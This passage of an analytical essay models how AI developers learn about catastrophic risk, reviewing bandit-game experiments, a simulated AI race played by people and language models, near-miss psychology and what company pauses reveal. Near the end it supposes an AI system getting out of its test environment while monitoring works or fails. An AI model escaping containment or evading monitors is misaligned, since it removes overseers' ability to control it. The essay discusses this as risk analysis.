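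The biggest uncertainty in Gan's model is how much safety research can achieve in that time. In his main scenario, the most advanced system would, without protection, have 57 times the monthly hazard that the regulator allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. He estimates that this would take about 17 months if the laboratory put all its computing power into safety. Learning first and developing afterwards cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The starting figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements.

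The same group has suggested capping each company's risk at, for example, 1% a month, with outside assessors judging whether the company complies. That judgment could be hard because it depends on which of the two priors an assessor holds. If a laboratory adds one unit a month and has safely passed 50, an assessor with the bounded prior would put the next month's step risk at 2% and order a slowdown, while one with the long-tailed prior would put it at 0.67% and let the laboratory continue. More data from the levels already reached wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

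A laboratory does learn something about state risk by staying at one level. If it spends two quiet years at level 50, the rule for quiet years applies to the hazard of a level-50 system, and the laboratory has reason to worry less about that system. It learns nothing about the step to level 51, except perhaps through research it does in the meantime.

### What if the disaster has already been set off?

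In the models so far, crossing the threshold causes disaster immediately. Liski and Salanié study thresholds that set off a catastrophe some time before it becomes visible. They compare this to skating on thinning ice. The trigger is the first crack, which the skater in their model cannot hear. The ice then holds for a while, and how badly things end depends on how far the skater still is from the shore.

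Past steps may already have triggered a disaster that has not yet arrived. Liski and Salanié call the probability of this the legacy of the past. Suppose a developer jumps from level 0 to level 50, and a triggered disaster takes five years on average to arrive.

| Years since the jump without a disaster | Chance it is under way, bounded prior | Chance it is under way, long-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
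| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 27% | 16% |
| 10 | 12% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 1% |

The first row matters most for a fast-moving field. On the day the developer reaches level 50, it has no evidence that level 50 is safe. If it had climbed steadily over ten years, the bounded prior would give a 30% chance on arrival instead of 50%, because the effects of the early steps would have had time to appear. If laboratories release stronger systems every few months and the harm takes years to appear, most of their record is too recent to provide much evidence of safety.

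What a planner should do about this legacy is less obvious than it may seem. In the notation used here, Liski and Salanié find that a planner stops climbing when

gain from one more unit = μ/(μ + r) · [(1 − m)·h·L + m·L′]

Here m is the chance that the disaster is already under way, and μ is the yearly rate at which a triggered disaster arrives. L is the damage it would do, and L′ is the extra damage if it struck at a capability level one unit higher. If a planner has probably not triggered the disaster, it worries about h, the chance of doing so now, but if it probably has, it worries only about making the damage worse.

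Suppose the earlier developer is at level 40, with the bounded prior and a D of 1,000. One more unit is worth 20. If no disaster is under way, the expected loss from that unit is 24, so the developer should stay where it is. If a disaster is certainly coming, the loss is only 16, because the unit only slightly increases the income that the disaster will destroy. The developer should then keep climbing and enjoy the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

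If the damage instead rose by 60 with each unit, the cost in the second case would be 48, and the developer should retreat. As quiet years passed, the legacy would fade and the developer could climb again. Liski and Salanié find the same pattern in epidemic policy, where the best response can be a strict early lockdown and then a gradual return to infection levels as high as before or higher.

Which case fits AI depends on whether reducing capability would limit the harm once something had gone wrong. It probably would for a system that was slowly corrupting financial records. A catastrophe that would destroy everything at any capability level belongs with the fatalist case. I would be wary of drawing practical advice from the fatalist case, since the model's planner cannot find and stop a disaster that has already been triggered. If a developer had even a modest chance of doing so, a high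 legacy would be a reason to pause and look for one.

### Can survivors learn anything from having survived?

A more basic objection to learning from a clean record is that anyone alive to look at it will find no catastrophe that killed everyone. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of events that could have prevented them from existing.

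Imagine 200 worlds. Half are high-risk, with a 50% chance of a major accident each decade, and half are low-risk, with a 10% chance. Nine in ten accidents kill everyone. After one decade, the worlds look like this.

| What happened | High-risk worlds | Low-risk worlds | Share that are high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| An accident, with survivors | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| An accident, with no survivors | 45 | 9 | 83% |

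Accidents happened in 60 of the 200 worlds, or 30%. Of the 146 worlds with survivors, only 6 had an accident, or 4%. If the survivors estimated the accident rate by counting the accidents in their pooled records, they would badly underestimate it.

But survivors normally want to know which kind of world they live in. Of the 140 worlds with a clean record, 50 are high-risk, so the people in them have a 36% chance of living in a high-risk world. If accidents never killed anyone, a clean record would still occur in 50 high-risk worlds and 90 low-risk ones, and the chance would still be 36%. For people who have seen an accident, it is 83% either way. Deadlier accidents leave fewer observers, but they don't change what a given record implies about how often accidents happen.

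In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas defends a similar conclusion and denies that the shadow produces a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the same view. A prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman missed could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

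A survivor would get a different answer only if it took its survival for granted and asked how likely a clean record is among survivors. That likelihood is 91% in high-risk worlds and 99% in low-risk ones, so its estimate of the chance that it is in a high-risk world would fall only from 50% to 48%. If only one world exists, I think this reasoning is a mistake, because it ignores that high-risk worlds are less likely to have survivors. The case is harder if the universe contains so many civilisations that some would survive whatever the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in that position should reason as if picked at random from the survivors alone, and the objection still has some force for those who think so.

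The objection matters less when the threshold is unknown. A player that has reached level 50 knows that the threshold is not below 50, however it interprets its survival. It could only refuse to update its view of which prior is right. The undecided observer from earlier would then stay at 50% for the long-tailed prior instead of moving to 57%, and would put the next unit's risk at 1.33% instead of 1.24%. The choice of prior makes a far larger difference, since the risk is 0.67% under the long-tailed prior and 2% under the other.

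## How do people and AI companies respond to risk and accidents in practice?

The models assume that players apply Bayes' rule correctly and work out the best plans for themselves and their rivals, but real people may do neither. Economists have tested some of the models' predictions by paying volunteers to play bandit games, and two studies from 2026 put people and language models into a simplified AI race.

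### Do people wait for each other to experiment?

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had 100 people in Sydney play the good-news game of Keller and colleagues. At every moment, each player chose between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one, which was equally likely to be good or worthless. A good one paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds, while a worthless one never paid. Games lasted two minutes on average, and players could not tell when one would end.

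They played in groups of two or three and could see each other's choices and winnings. In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or worthless for everyone, so players could learn from each other. In the other half, each player's option was good or worthless independently, so players could not learn about their own option by watching others.

With these payoffs, a lone player should keep trying until it is 77% sure that the option is worthless, and a cooperating pair should keep trying until it is 90% sure. In the Markov equilibria, at least one member of a pair free-rides whenever the players are between 66% and 77% sure that the option is worthless.

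| What players did | Pairs who could learn from each other | Pairs who could not | Threes who could learn from each other | Threes who could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the risky option where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Took the risky option where theory predicts none | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Followed a simple cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one player experimenting | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |

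People free-rode in cases where theory predicts it. In those cases, players who could learn from each other took the risky option about half the time, while players who couldn't took it more than three-quarters of the time. Learning from each other also raised earnings by about 20% in pairs and 45% in groups of three, although the gain for pairs could be due to chance.

Their timing was less accurate. The second row covers more optimistic beliefs, where a player's best choice is to take the risk whatever the others do, yet people also held back there. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have been aiming for the free-riding range and missed it. In pairs, risk-taking fell more sharply between the two ranges when players could learn from each other, which supports this explanation, but this was not the case in groups of three.

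The last two rows bear on which equilibrium players follow, a question that theory leaves open. Hörner and colleagues propose that players keep each other going by threatening to stop. In the best equilibrium of this kind, everyone would behave like a lone player and stop at the same moment, so players would follow cutoffs equally often whether or not they could learn from each other. But most players who could learn from each other switched back and forth, and one often went ahead while the rest watched. This looks much more like the turn-taking in the equilibria of Keller and colleagues, even though taking turns requires more complicated coordination than stopping together.

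People also persisted for too long. A few games lasted long enough that players had reason to be more than 77% sure the option was worthless, and at that point nobody should have taken it. Players who could learn only from their own results still took it between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time, and the other players took it between a third and a half of the time.

### Do groups learn too little?

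Other experiments also find that people think strategically, but their results differ on whether groups end up learning too little. In *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) gave one of two players less to lose from trying the risky option, which made it clear who should go first. Players took account of the chance to learn from each other, but they generally experimented too little. Boyce and colleagues attribute this to mistakes and somewhat pessimistic starting beliefs, not to a dislike of risk.

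*Be My Guinea Pig* uses a similar game. When only one player went first, it was the predicted player in at least 96% of cases. So people seem to have little trouble deciding who goes first when one of them plainly has more reason to. This gives some support to the earlier example in which an optimist experiments while a pessimist watches, though the players in that example differ in their beliefs, not their costs.

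Kwon, in *Strategic Experimentation with Uniform Bandit*, found that groups can learn more than theory predicts. The typical person playing alone produced almost exactly the predicted amount of information. With others, people tended to produce more than they did alone, although in the model a group should produce no more than a single player. They responded only to the current belief and ignored the others' past actions, so threats to stop cannot explain the extra effort. This also gives some support to the Markov assumption, at least in games where players want only information from each other.

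Teams may do better still. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) studied pairs in which both members received the reward if either succeeded. In theory, people in such a team should try less hard when their partner can see their effort, because seeing it fail makes the partner more pessimistic. Brütt found that they tried harder. They seemed to understand that failures would discourage their partner, but apparently wanted to lead by example. They also put more effort into a joint project than into separate ones, which again contradicts the theory.

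Rival AI companies don't usually share the rewards of each other's successes, so these results probably apply more to joint safety research than to the race. If companies set up a common project to test for a danger, Brütt's results suggest it would help to let each company see how much the others contributed.

Brütt also asked people what they believed, and they revised their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. Suppose players in an AI race moved the logarithm of their odds only half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Ten quiet player-years would then lower a 50% belief in danger to 38% instead of 27%. If two players started at 50% and 95%, the gap between their beliefs would widen for about 29 quiet player-years instead of 15, so disagreements about danger would last even longer than the theory implies.

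Hoelzemann and Klein cite earlier work by Anderson in which people playing alone experimented less than they should have, but were willing to pay more for perfect information than theory predicts. If AI developers have the same bias, they would be more willing to fund a decisive safety test than to learn gradually from experience, which would be good if that experience was dangerous.

In all these games, players are rewarded for success and can lose only time, money or effort. When experimenting can cause a breakdown, free-riding should be strongest at the start instead of the end, and a player that goes first risks a loss it cannot recover. The experiments therefore give much stronger support to the general prediction that people free-ride on information than to any particular cutoff for a dangerous technology.

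### What happens when people race and know the risk?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to play companies in a technological race. In every round, two players each chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

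Unsafe development also paid better in the short run. A player who chose it earned 2.4 units that round instead of 1 if the rival chose safe development, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival also chose unsafe development. At the end, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which the players split if they were level.

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a personal setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair knew its maximum, and players could see their current risk on the screen. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a known risk, not how they learn about an unknown one.

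The table shows what the rules imply for a race of average length, followed by what people did from the second round onwards.

| Maximum setback risk | Average payoff if both are always safe | Average payoff if both are always unsafe | Average payoff from always being safe against a rival that never is | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
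| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, both players do far better if both are always safe, but a player still loses by staying safe against a rival that is always unsafe. Mutual safety is also hard to sustain, because one unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that makes none. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's average payoff from 59 to about 99.

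Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with one of 60%, and found that they were not. The researchers had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, to predict how they raced, but found no link.

The researchers added the 10% version later, after seeing how people behaved in the other two. People chose unsafely about eight percentage points more often in that version. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary figures show this increase.) However, the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the people in the 10% version came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. When the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk has no clear effect on choices after the first round.

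In Fernández Domingos and Han's model of the game, the level of risk matters a great deal. Players who respond strongly to payoffs mostly choose unsafely when the setback risk is 10% or 60%, and safely when it is 90%. To fit people's actual choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the response to payoffs 200 times weaker and let players switch strategies at random more often. People may have found the setback risk hard to weigh against the prize, or may have cared about winning for its own sake.

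### Did players follow their rivals?

Since the planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 people made after the first round. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had just chosen unsafely, a player's odds of doing so were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose unsafely half the time would then do so about 70% of the time.

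Even this pattern depends on how the data are analysed. Some pairs may have taken more risks than others throughout, which would make their members look as if they were copying each other. The effect is much smaller in an analysis that accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking. For a player who was level with its rival and had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the rival raises the odds of an unsafe choice in response by only about a third, which is just short of statistical significance.

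The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, being further ahead seemed to slightly raise their odds of choosing unsafely again. The effect of race position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing unsafely.

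People who made an unsafe choice in the first round also had about one-third higher odds of making further unsafe choices later, although this link weakens when the analysis includes the rest of the race history. All these factors together explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices, and a new experiment would have to confirm these links.

If people do copy their rivals, they are breaking the Markov rule. Once a player knows both positions and its own setback risk, the rival's last move does not change future payoffs. It matters only for predicting the rival's next move, or as something to reward or punish. Kwon's subjects ignored each other's past actions, but they were not competing for anything. People may pay much more attention to a rival's last move in a race with a prize.

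Copying could spread restraint as well as risk-taking, so a company that slowed down might lead its rivals to slow down too. In a Markov model, this could happen only if the slowdown changed the rivals' beliefs or positions. The players in the experiment, though, could see every choice immediately, and restraint that depends on a rival's behaviour is harder to sustain when that behaviour stays hidden for long, as the earlier example of racing and pacing shows. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more careful with a danger to everyone.

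### Do language models race as people do?

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the people in the original experiment. The table shows how often each chose unsafely in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
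| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded to different information. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped to predict a player's next choice. The rival's previous choice mattered most for people, accounting for 48% of the total, and also for Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players. For two of the Gemini models, the best predictor was the stated level of risk, which people had largely ignored.

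People's play varied far more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues grouped races with similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 race followed one of two. A model can match the human average without playing like a person. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but about half of its races fit none of the common patterns.

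It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, since a model can make a sensible-looking series of moves even after losing track of the race. Pham and colleagues gave a thorough comprehension test to a different and fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%.

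A few words in the prompt about a player's personality could affect its risk-taking as much as its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt gave it a personality near the top of a risk-taking scale, it made more unsafe choices when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

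Researchers can cheaply run thousands of simulated races this way, but these results suggest that using them to predict how companies would behave would give answers that depend heavily on which model played the companies and how the prompt described them. The models were also told the risk, so the comparison cannot show whether they would learn from a record without accidents or free-ride on a rival's experience.

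### When does a lucky escape make people bolder?

In the bandit models, a player always recognises a warning event as a warning. Research on disasters suggests that people often take such events as reassurance instead. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, in which only chance prevented a failure. Managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling from the calculated risk, so someone could know the statistics and still take more risks after a near miss.

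The running example shows how serious this mistake could be. Suppose a dangerous technology causes a disaster about once in ten player-years and a near miss equally often, while a safe one never causes a disaster but produces what looks like a near miss once in 50 player-years. A company that puts the danger at 50% then has one near miss in a year and no disaster. It should raise its estimate to about 81%, well above a lone actor's cutoff of 60%. If it ignores the near miss and counts only the absence of a disaster, it will lower its estimate to 48% and carry on.

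Both readings are based on the record. The company that carries on is right that there was no disaster, and a year without one is mildly reassuring by itself, but the company mistakenly leaves out how close it came to one.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that when people see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, they underestimate later dangers and take more risk. Depending on the type of near miss, people may take precautions instead. The paper's examples include hurricanes and oil rigs in the path of a storm.

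A false alarm doesn't always make people complacent. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no evidence that the false alarm made people less willing to leave when the second, Fran, approached.

Tinsley and colleagues count an event as a near miss only if chance produced the good outcome, so they exclude crises that people averted at the last minute. AI developers would need to make a similar distinction. Suppose an AI system gets out of its test environment and a monitoring system stops it as intended. The developer has learned that the test environment can fail and that the monitoring can work. If the monitoring also failed, and the AI system did no harm only because it happened not to find anything it could damage, the developer has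 learned that both can fail. The public record might look the same in both cases, since nobody was hurt.

A company also has reasons to credit good design when luck prevented harm. Customers and regulators would rather hear that the safeguards worked, and employees who believe it will feel safer about the next system. An outside investigator could ask what would have happened if one or two chance details had been different, which a count of harmful incidents doesn't show.

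### What would a company's pause reveal?

Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, companies answer to courts, governments, customers and staff. A company that pauses after an accident may have become more worried about its technology, but it may also want to limit its legal liability, protect its reputation or close a security hole. Outsiders can struggle to tell these reasons apart.

The earlier test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. If a company paused only after an alarm, news of the pause would raise an observer's belief in danger from 30% to 63%, just as a trusted report of the alarm would. After a public accident, however, the company might pause 90% of the time if its test raised an alarm and, because of outside pressure, 60% of the time if it didn't. News of the pause would then raise the observer's belief from 30% to only 35%.

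With that much pressure to pause, a decision to carry on would be more revealing. It would lower the observer's belief from 30% to 17%, because few companies would resist the pressure if their test had found signs of danger. But this assumes that the company is not racing. If it feared losing its lead, it might carry on whatever the test found, and the observer would learn very little about the danger from its decision.

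A company that ends a pause must have some reason other than the passage of time, because pausing alone produces no evidence about the danger. It may have fixed the fault, or its research may have shown that the danger was smaller than it feared. It may also have given in to competition while still believing the danger was as high as when it stopped. Observers cannot tell which explanation is right from the length of the pause. They would need to know what the company tested or changed during the pause, and whether it would have restarted if the results had been bad.

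Limiting a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, is also ambiguous. It may be a way to learn about the risks, but a company confident that its system is safe might do the same to reduce its liability or to keep a valuable model away from competitors.

Public support for slowing down, such as rival leaders' agreement with Amodei in September 2026, is weaker evidence than a pause because a company gives up less by voicing support. Talk can still help people cooperate. Hoelzemann and Klein cite an experiment by Oprea, Charness and Friedman in which people contributed more to a common good when they could adjust their contributions continuously instead of in separate rounds, but only if they could also communicate freely. The players could match words to actions almost at once, which would be harder for AI companies without a reliable way to see each other's work.

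When one company pauses after an accident and its rival does not, the rival may have been more confident beforehand, so the accident did not worry it enough to stop. It may also think that something specific to the other company's systems caused the accident, or it may have taken a near miss as reassurance. Or it may be just as worried but unwilling to fall behind.

These explanations call for different remedies. More information about the accident could change the mind of a rival that had misread it, but would not help if the rival was already worried and felt forced to race. A binding agreement for everyone to pause would appeal to the worried rival but not to the confident one. A rival's response to an offer of such an agreement could therefore reveal more about its beliefs than its decision to carry on, as long as it expected the others to keep their word.
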